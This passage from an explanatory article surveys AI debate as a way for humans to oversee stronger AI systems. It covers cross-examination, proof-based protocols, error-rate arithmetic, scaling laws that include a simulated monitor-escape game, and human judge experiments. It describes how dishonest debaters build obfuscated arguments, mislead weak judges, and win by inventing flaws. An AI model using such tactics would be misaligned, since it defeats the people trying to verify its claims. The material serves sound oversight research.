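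In the engineer's case, the opponent takes a copy of the first AI as it was just after it stated the 45-minute figure, and asks whether that figure is an average or a minimum. The copy doesn't know which half of the calculation the opponent will attack. If it consistently answers "average", the opponent attacks the second half, and if it consistently answers "minimum", the first. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the engineer two conflicting answers, and she can see the conflict without knowing any chemistry.

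Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the range at 5 and counts the 5 on both sides. The opponent asks a copy of the debater what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy answers "more than 5 and at most 10". That leaves only 7, so the claim of two primes in the upper range is false. If the copy had included 5, the ranges would have overlapped, and the opponent could have objected that the total counts 5 twice.

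Language models are easy to copy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, one can run the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed. If an AI's copies answer every question about every step consistently, the AI has in effect specified the whole calculation, even though nobody has written it out. This is why cross-examination adds so much in theory. In Barnes and colleagues' idealised model, it extends debate from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to the much larger class NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long.

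Their evidence from real debates is only that questioning copies "seems to help in practice". Questioning copies is also hard to test with people, so they proposed a substitute with teams of two, in which one member of each team waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit later events, Bob's partner comes in, sees the debate only up to the earlier point, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then guesses which of the two answers came from Bob's partner, and Alice's team wins the debate if the guess is right.

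The researchers hadn't tried this, and commenters quickly found problems. A blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should call for the test as soon as its chance of convincing the judge falls below 50 per cent. One commenter suggested yes-or-no questions instead, with Bob's team losing if its two members disagree. The same commenter pointed out that Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently, and another added that Bob's team could avoid disagreement by always saying yes. These objections concern the version for people and may not matter for AIs.

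One objection that does apply to AIs is that the two debaters may not know the same things. The argument for cross-examination assumes they do, because they are copies of one model. A commenter replied that two copies with different puzzles to solve would each spend their time on their own puzzle. If so, the opponent may not know what the first AI has in mind or what to ask. Someone in the thread suggested that the debaters share their internal computations as well as their trained weights. That might work, but a utility that bought its two systems from different companies couldn't do it.

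Another commenter asked about questions that contain a vague term, such as whether viruses are alive, where narrowing the dispute never leads to a fact that settles it. "Safe" could be such a term, so it would help if the engineer set a numerical standard for it before the debate starts.

Cross-examination rewards an AI for being unpredictable to the opponent's copy of the model while still agreeing with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues thought the resulting game probably had no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. They also worried about flawed arguments too long for either debater to search, a problem that later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), try to solve.

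### The version with proofs

The theorem in the 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which left open whether an honest debater with ordinary resources could keep up with a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the honest debater can, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. They call their protocols doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less.

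Theoretical papers on debate treat the task as a written plan in which some steps call for human judgement. They represent that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. A debater that consults the oracle is predicting what people would say. When the judge consults it, actual people answer, so the number of times the judge does this measures the human effort. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the simplest kind of oracle, which always gives the same yes or no to the same question.

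With an oracle of that kind, the judge needs to make only one check, like the engineer. The first AI writes out every step of the plan's execution, the opponent names one step, and the judge checks whether that step follows from the entries it depends on. An honest first AI with a true claim passes whichever step the opponent names. If the claim is false, at least one step doesn't follow, and an opponent that reruns the plan will find it.

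But people disagree, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to judgements that vary. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has a plan for reviewing the published studies. One step excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. If three quarters of people would say that a certain study has one, neither "flawed" nor "not flawed" is exactly the right entry. The first AI therefore has to state probabilities:

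1. At each step, the first AI states the probability that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
2. The AIs draw the entry at random with that probability. Two random numbers go into the draw, one from a copy of each AI, so neither AI can steer the result if the other's number is really random.
3. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and challenge the probability stated there. It gets only one challenge, because a challenge ends the debate.
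4. After a challenge, the judge puts that one question to a sample of people. If the share who say yes is too far from the stated probability, the first AI loses. Otherwise it wins.
5. If the opponent never challenges, the last entry becomes the verdict.

In the caffeine review, the first AI might say that 75 per cent of people would call a study flawed. If the opponent challenges this and about 75 per cent of the raters call it flawed, the first AI wins the whole debate, however many other steps the review had.

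There is a loophole. The first AI could shade every probability by an amount too small to detect, and over a long plan the small errors might add up to a different answer. To close it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the plan not be too sensitive. If O and O′ are two versions of human judgement, then the plan has to satisfy

|P(plan says yes using O) − P(plan says yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

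A small K means small errors in the judgements have a small effect on the outcome. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of the paper, illustrate this with a survey. The average of a thousand yes-or-no answers barely changes if a few of them are wrong. But a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so a plan that depended on that would have a very large K. They argue that it would hardly be meaningful to run such a plan on human judgements.

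The theorem has two parts, called completeness and soundness. Completeness covers true claims, meaning those for which the plan would return yes with probability at least 2/3. An honest first AI defending a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. Soundness covers false claims, meaning those for which the plan would return yes with probability below 1/3. An honest opponent limits the first AI's chance of winning with a false claim to at most 2/5, whatever the first AI does.

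The proof reaches 2/5 by adding three sources of error: 1/3 for the plan giving the wrong answer, 1/150 for distortions too slight to catch, and 3/50 for unlucky samples. The gap between 3/5 and 2/5 is small for a single debate. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it, but raising the chance of a correct verdict from 60 to 95 per cent takes about 65 independent debates.

### How many human judgements does the guarantee need?

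Brown-Cohen and colleagues advertise a constant amount of human judgement, meaning that the amount doesn't grow with the length of the plan. The constant itself is in the protocol. They set d = 150K, rounded up, and the judge draws 192 × d² × log 100 samples after a challenge. The logarithm is the natural one, since the error bound in the proof is a power of e. For K = 1 this gives

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million samples.

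The sample must be this large because the first AI loses only if its stated probability differs from the sample's share by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. By comparison, an opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

K = 1 is an easy case, roughly the sensitivity of a plan whose outcome depends on a single judgement. K can reach 40 if the errors in a forty-step plan add up in full. The number of samples grows with the square of K, so the judge would then need about 32 billion judgements.

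A simpler alternative to debate is to carry out the plan once and ask a person at every step that needs a judgement. This would give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, which is better than 3/5. With these constants and K = 1, debate therefore saves human effort only on plans that need more than about 20 million judgements.

The theorem is still useful as an asymptotic result, which describes how the work required grows as plans get longer, and its constants could probably be much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using somewhat different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the Lean version. But the theorem isn't evidence that a handful of human judgements is enough in practice when people disagree. Fortunately, the engineer's disputes are mostly of the simpler kind. One careful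 reader can tell, for example, whether the table covers water at 5 degrees.

A newer paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), gives much smaller numbers, but for a different quantity, the number of bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. It models the computation as s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The first AI writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the opponent's message, which is log₂(s) bits long, then that gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits.

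For forty gates, the judge reads nine bits in total, six of them only to find where to look. For a million gates, the total is 23. The judge can't do much better if the right answer could depend on any one of a million input bits. Reading 20 bits, with each choice based on the bits already read, can lead to only about a million different places, so the judge needs about 20 reads to be able to reach every input bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough for an input of that size, however complex the problem. That seems a little optimistic, since by their own formula a computation with a trillion gates would take 43.

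The same method works on the judging itself. If judging a debate would take a long calculation, the first AI can write out that calculation too, and the opponent can point to a wrong step in it. The result therefore covers every problem that debate can settle efficiently. Applying the method to the engineer would require writing down exactly how she reasons, which nobody can do.

Reading a bit is also much less work than making a judgement. The engineer might spend ten minutes deciding whether a table applies to her plant, and the count of bits leaves out that time. The 2026 result also assumes all-powerful debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings nobody can inspect, and questions of human value as open problems. The two papers show that the judge's work can stay small as the claim gets larger, but neither gives a realistic figure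 for how much work a human judge would have with today's AIs.

The second AI may not be necessary either. The 2023 paper justifies using competing provers by pointing out that the most famous theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations of this kind. If these turn out to be practical, the engineer may not need an opposing AI for some claims.

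### What the judge has verified at the end

If the opponent's objection is correct, the engineer has seen for herself that the argument fails. If it is wrong, she has verified one step, and her confidence in the other thirty-nine still depends on inferring that an able opponent would have attacked a worse step if there had been one.

The proofs support this inference only if the opponent follows the honest strategy. With such an opponent, soundness holds whatever the first AI does. The theorem shows that a good strategy exists and that the game rewards it, which is a reason to hope that training will find it. The theorem does not show whether the particular system the engineer is using has found it.

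Barnes and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they wrote instructions for their judges. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so that anything both sides accepted could count as true. They argued that it doesn't matter if this assumption is false, as long as it makes honesty the winning strategy. But the engineer wants to know whether this calculation is right, and if both AIs are wrong about step 31, the assumption leads her to accept their mistake.

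The researchers also told judges to assume, if a debate ended with no contested objections, that there were no other obvious objections worth accepting. The researchers were "pretty sure" this inference was wrong, because what a debater concedes or contests depends on its chances. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that gives it a better chance, even a bad one. An honest debater may concede a bad objection if contesting it looks riskier. So the engineer can't take every objection as a sign of a real weakness, or every concession as an admission of error.

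The forty steps might all be correct and still omit the by-products that the new disinfectant forms. In the simplest version of the 2023 protocols, both sides accept the plan in advance, and the opponent can only object that the first AI has departed from it. In another version, the first AI proposes and justifies the plan, and the opponent can attack that justification as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this version works too, provided that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. The engineer should therefore ask the first AI to justify its choice of these forty steps, and let the opponent attack that justification too.

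Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to do their checking mainly during training. Once the system is in use, the AIs still debate, but no human judges the result. If the opponent doesn't point out a flaw, the user trusts the first AI's answer without verifying any of the steps.

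## How strong is the evidence that a claim survived?

Suppose the opposing AI has attacked the disinfection calculation and failed to bring it down. How confident the engineer should now be depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability that she gave the claim before the exchange. Let d be the chance that the opponent, faced with a false claim, refutes it to this judge's satisfaction, and let f be the chance that a true claim wrongly falls. Bayes' theorem then gives

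P(true given survival) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

If p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, the engineer's confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.82 when d is 0.8 and to 0.56 when d is 0.3. It stays at 0.50 when d is 0.1, because true and false claims then fall equally often and she learns nothing from seeing one survive. Goldman makes the same point about an expert who would agree with a colleague whether or not the colleague was right.

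Survival multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 4.5 when d is 0.8 and only about 1.3 when d is 0.3. Surviving a weak opponent therefore adds little to an engineer's confidence. If she starts at 0.90 and the claim survives an opponent with d = 0.3, she ends at 0.92. To get from even odds to 95 per cent, she needs an opponent with d slightly above 0.95. Surviving a second debate raises the odds further only to the extent that the second opponent would catch errors the first one missed, and two copies of one model may well miss the same errors.

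Roughly, a false claim is rejected when the opponent notices the flaw, the opponent raises it, and the judge accepts the objection. If each step happens nine times in ten, d is only 0.73. So d depends on the judge and the kind of error in the claim, as well as on the opposing AI.

The other error rate, f, has less effect on how much she can trust a surviving claim. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.4 while d stays at 0.8 lowers her confidence only from 0.82 to 0.75, but the utility would then discard four in ten of its sound calculations.

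### Measured error rates

An overall accuracy score combines d and f, so the most useful experiments count the two kinds of error separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a way to label answers for training. A stronger model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, the judge, labelled it right or wrong. Across five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the study compared these labels with those from consultancy, where the judge heard only the solver.

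The critic helped in three pairings. Judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so d rose and f hardly changed. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws in right ones. The consultants' explanations had made judges more likely to agree with a solution, whether it was right or wrong.

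Raising d by ten points increases the engineer's confidence in a surviving claim more when d is already high. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 increases that confidence from 0.64 to 0.69, while raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 increases confidence from 0.82 to 0.90.

The steady f is encouraging, but it may not hold in her case. These critics were free to agree and had not been trained to win. An opponent rewarded for every claim it defeats has a reason to invent flaws. The critics that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained without a length limit won almost every time, so they must have defeated sound solutions as well as unsound ones.

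In the other two pairings the critic made no measurable difference, and Elasky and colleagues found two ways in which these pairings differed from the rest. First, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough to make it useful. Second, the judge mostly stopped checking solutions for itself. One of these judges, a 20-billion-parameter model, worked through the problem in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and in the rest it summarised what the critic had said. The judges that benefited from a critic worked through the problem in at least 91 per cent of their correct verdicts when they heard one.

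Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the effect depends on wording. In one pairing, a simpler instruction to the judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3 on a combined accuracy measure. Still, the first condition is plausible. The 2018 proposal specifies an opponent that matches the debater. For the engineer, it also matters whether the opponent is better than she is at recognising a bad calculation, which is likely for reaction kinetics but less likely for how her own plant behaves.

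Simulations reported by Zhang and colleagues give rough estimates of d and f. One model defends its answer to a multiple-choice question while a second, usually weaker, model questions it and decides whether to accept the answer. The second model is therefore both opponent and judge. An answer counts as surviving if the questioner accepts it and the defender has never changed it. The last column below applies the formula with p = 0.5.

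| Questions | Defender and questioner | False answers that survived | True answers that survived | P(true) after survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 0.92 |
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 0.67 |
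| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 0.44 |

The second and fourth rows use the same two models. On the science questions, survival multiplied the odds that an answer was true by about 4.5, but on the harder exam, false answers survived at least as often as true ones. The gap on the harder exam could be chance, so 0.44 is better read as no evidence than as evidence against the answer. An engineer who had seen only the science results would have trusted the same models far too much on harder questions. Any track record built on questions that people have already settled carries the same risk.

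She might instead test the opponent by planting errors. In two further runs, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and had it defend a wrong one. Its wrong answers survived in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 of 198 when they also told it that its questioner was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 7 in 47 for its sincere mistakes. Seven is a small number, but the difference probably arises because sincere mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for both models, while the planted ones covered every question, including the easy ones. If so, testing an opponent with planted errors overstates how well it will catch sincere mistakes.

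### What happens to d as the debaters get stronger?

The engineer's abilities will stay about the same while the AIs improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseer and overseen in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They rated models on general ability and separately on skill in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game of hiding and finding faults in programs, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its monitor.

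"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rates are 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for the hidden faults and 9.4 for the escape game, and they fall further as the overseen system grows stronger.

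Debate appears to do far better than the other games, but a judge who picks between two debaters by coin toss is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The chain may have just one link, so the estimate for a single debate across that gap can't exceed 51.7 per cent either. If the judge errs equally often on true and false claims, surviving the debate would raise a claim's probability of being true from 0.50 to at most 0.52.

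These are extrapolations from prompted models, and the detailed results are somewhat more encouraging than the overall one. In debates over a set of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The shortfall therefore seems to come mostly from weak judges. If that held for people, the engineer's d might not fall much as debaters improve, though it might never have been high. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern for judges and debaters on two other question sets, but on a fourth, more capable models did no better in either role. None of their debaters had been trained with rewards for winning, and a debater trained that way might well get better at misleading the engineer.

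### Flaws that neither debater can find

A weak critic or a careless judge lowers d, but d can also fall sharply when the opponent is honest and able. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), which drew on debates between people, attributes this to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. The conclusion of such an argument can survive even when both debaters know it is false.

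For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known quick way to find its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that no range contains one. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If it guesses, the debater divides the chosen range into ten again. This repeats until the judge checks a single small range, almost certainly finds no factor there, and rules for the dishonest debater.

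Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so its silence about the location means little. They worried more about their physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been using. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, about ten of twenty such subclaims will be false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

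The judge then hears one side say that every step is very probably fine, and the other say that there is a mistake it can't locate. She hears the same thing when a true claim rests on a long argument and a dishonest opponent makes vague accusations. If she rejects both kinds of argument, f rises along with d, and if she accepts both, d falls to nearly zero. Either way, d and f end up almost equal, and the factor (1 − f)/(1 − d) is close to one.

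A judge can't identify dishonest arguments by length alone, because honest ones can be just as long. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and these already had about 30 steps. To rule for the honest side on a single step, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of it, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

Even a very capable AI may fail to find the flaw, because people and models often know things in a form that doesn't break down into steps. The opposing AI might correctly judge from thousands of similar plants that the engineer's change is unsafe, but not know which line of the calculation is wrong. This is a minor problem with forty written steps, because the opponent can check them all. It becomes serious when the argument is too long to search. Barnes and Christiano think debate may then be trustworthy only for arguments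 that are small enough to search, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would need many flaws.

### Protocols in which the opponent need not find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* develops the second of those options by changing the opponent's task. The first AI, the prover, breaks its claim into a few subclaims. The opponent, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the exchange on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. At each level, the estimate is compared with the estimator's own figures for the level below or, at the bottom, with the person's judgement. The prover gains in proportion to any discrepancy, but only if it named the direction correctly.

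Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.1 of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is most likely true, so the estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore has almost nothing to gain, and the estimator wins when neither side can locate a flaw.

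That reverses the burden of proof and makes an honest prover's task harder. An honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim, and its argument has to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some reasonably small ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

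The engineer's calculation is the opposite kind of argument. All forty steps must be right, so ρ is 40. The protocol rejects a true claim supported only by unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This protects the opponent's d but makes f worse.

The guarantee also concerns the prover's average reward over many questions. This gives a reason to expect that training will favour right answers, but it does not ensure that the judge will reach the right verdict on a particular question. The estimator's good strategy depends on the prover's and may need much more computation. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3k), where k is the number of subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in a way that did not work.

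The later protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes most of these limits. The first AI lists its subclaims and says which are true. The opponent may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and if the objection is correct, the first AI loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one. The opponent needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but doesn't have to know which one is false.

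Suppose the first AI says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim, when in fact fewer than half do. Then it must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, and checking one of the 66 at random would reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If it had said 50 of 99, a single misreported study would have been enough to change the outcome, and the opponent could have won by pointing to that study.

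Under these rules, playing honestly is the best strategy for each side on every individual question, whatever the other side does. This is a much stronger property than good behaviour on average, but d is small for each debate. If the argument has k levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵏ. For ρ = 4 and three levels that is 1 in 64, so surviving one run would be almost no evidence for the claim. At that rate, catching a false claim 95 per cent of the time takes 191 runs, each of which may end with a question to a person. That is still far fewer checks than the 970,299 needed to cover every study at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels. An honest first AI with a stable argument survives every run, so f stays at zero.

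For the engineer's forty steps, the same calculation gives a chance of 1 in 40 per run, so she would need 119 runs, about three times the work of checking every step. The new protocol therefore doesn't help her unless someone can recast the argument, which is possible for some of it. A program can redo the argument's arithmetic, much as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument. The debate could then deal with questions where evidence accumulates, such as whether the published trials support this dose in cold water.

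Cleverer rules can't improve on this by much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that when every level of an argument has sensitivity ρ, a checker needs on the order of ρᵏ human judgements, even if it sees the whole argument and has an honest opponent's help. In the example with 64, the checker needs at least 58 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time. The proof treats people's judgement as a black box, as did earlier theoretical work on debate. To do better, someone would have to use knowledge of how people form their judgements or find some special structure in them, and nobody knows how to do either.

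### A judge who makes slips

In those theorems the person at the bottom of the argument is right by definition. The engineer might misread the temperature log. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their analysis of a person questioning a single AI. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and c the chance that she does it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

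1 − c(1 − q).

If the conference schedule from the first section has 100 requirements and fails exactly one, a random check done perfectly still passes it 99 times in 100. If the organiser does nine checks in ten correctly, she needs more than 300 passes in a row before the risk of accepting a bad schedule drops to 5 per cent. Extra checks raise d, but each one is also a chance to reject a good schedule by mistake, so they can raise f even faster. At her error rate, the guaranteed chance that a good schedule gets through that many checks is practically zero. Even if she makes only one mistake in a hundred checks, it is about 5 per cent.

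An opposing AI can help by making each check stronger evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that it names the flawed step of a false calculation 80 per cent of the time, and that the engineer judges the named step correctly 90 per cent of the time. Then d is at least 0.72 after one check and f is at most 0.1, so if the claim survives, her confidence in it rises from 0.50 to 0.76. If she never misjudged a step, it would rise to 0.83.

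Splitting a hard check into easy ones can also help a person catch errors. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices in the same total time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact test, but under the error rates they assume, the person does it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so a wrong product could pass with probability 6.2 per cent. Five rounds of a quick randomised test, each of which can miss a wrong product half the time, reduce that to 3.3 per cent, and a right product still passes with probability of at least 91 per cent. The advantage depends on how tiring the full multiplication is. When they halve its assumed difficulty, the full multiplication also meets both error targets.

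Nobody has yet measured c for real people doing checks like these. An average success rate wouldn't be enough for the guarantee, because the bound has to hold for whatever the AI shows the person checking, including accurate records laid out so that she is likely to misread them.

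## Do human judges get closer to the truth?

Nobody has measured how often people make mistakes in checks like the engineer's, but several research groups have measured how often people reach the right verdict. They give people questions with known answers and let them read a debate or question a consultant before deciding. The results vary a great deal with how much the judges could check for themselves.

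### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first attempts to help human judges through debate failed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues published two experiments, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Carro and colleagues summarise them as showing that short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate.

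A year later Michael and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same collection. The questions are about science-fiction stories that the debaters have read and the judge has not. Each question has a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge hardly helps. In 91 per cent of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability of between 45 and 55 per cent.

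The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop. In 154 debates between people, judges picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in 96 consultancies with a human expert. If there were no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04). That is only just significant, and the test treats the sessions as independent although the same people and stories recur. The team also began collecting data in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, so the two conditions didn't run side by side.

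Still, the errors suggest how the opponent helped. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. When debates ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46 per cent of cases. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or straight after changing her mind, before anyone could answer her latest reasoning. Irving and colleagues had tried to prevent this in 2018 by letting the debaters, not the judge, decide when a debate is over.

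Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and there the opponent made no detectable difference. Judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies. An opponent had little to add because GPT-4 was already unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. In consultancies, judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

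Stronger AI debaters brought the difference back. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of story. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. These judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

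Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with AI models as judges. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made verdicts less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about a text. But picking the best of 16 drafts, as the study did, puts far less pressure on a debater than training it to win.

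### Certified quotations and two kinds of gap

In both of these successful experiments, the debaters could quote the story to the judge, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only marked quotations. The judge therefore didn't need an opponent to know that the quoted words were in the story, because the software had done this local check for her.

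The judge still couldn't tell from a quotation whether the words meant what the debater claimed, or what the rest of the story contained. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, quotations revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average. The judge couldn't see the rest, so she relied on each debater to quote anything that damaged the other's case.

These experiments tested an opponent together with certified evidence, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. The GPT-4 debates hint that the evidence mattered. Human debaters showed the judge 362 characters of new quotation per round, out of 500 allowed, while GPT-4 showed 127, and having an opponent didn't help in the GPT-4 debates. But GPT-4 was also worse at answering its opponent's arguments, which could explain the result just as well.

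A second limit is that the debaters' advantage over the judge was an information gap. They had seen a story that she had not, and she could have answered the question herself if she had been given it and an hour. With a capability gap, the judge could read everything the debaters have read and still be unable to settle the question. The engineer faces both gaps. At step 23 she lacks information, but she understands the table as soon as someone shows it to her. For the reaction kinetics, having every relevant paper would not help her.

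AI debate is meant mainly for cases where the debaters are more capable than the judge, but its clearest successes come from cases where the debaters have information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues note that without a hidden text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did not find that debate consistently beat letting the judges, which were AI models, answer directly. The human debates closest to a capability gap are probably OpenAI's physics debates, in which researchers ran into obfuscated arguments.

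### Judges who already have an opinion

People have no stake in an invented story, but they often have strong views on the questions they want to ask an AI. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false. Experts had checked the 121 claims against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either copy.

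Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before the exchange to 70.1 per cent after it in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant.

Judges with mainstream views were right 71.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 55.9 per cent after a consultancy. For sceptics the figures were 69.0 and 64.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A direct test of whether debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptics was not significant (p = 0.13). The design is also a weaker test of prejudice than it looks, because a person's general attitude to the pandemic was a poor guide to how she would judge a specific claim. Before any exchange in the debate condition, sceptics judged 62.0 per cent of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64.2 per cent. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims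 about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### Claims without a source text

The newest and largest of these experiments, by Carro and colleagues, comes closest to making judges rely only on the opposing AI to check a claim. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated with no document to quote, arguing from what the model had learned in training. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited members of the public online as judges and told them not to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate, and the study used 507 people in all across several conditions.

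The claims were about ten scientific and technical developments. One pair of statements was about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned them and so constrained an existing market, while the false one was that the government only paid for exploratory research and gave up when it found the idea unworkable. The debater defending the false statement had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. It told the judge that you can't ban something that doesn't exist, and its opponent cited Concorde as a counterexample.

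Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

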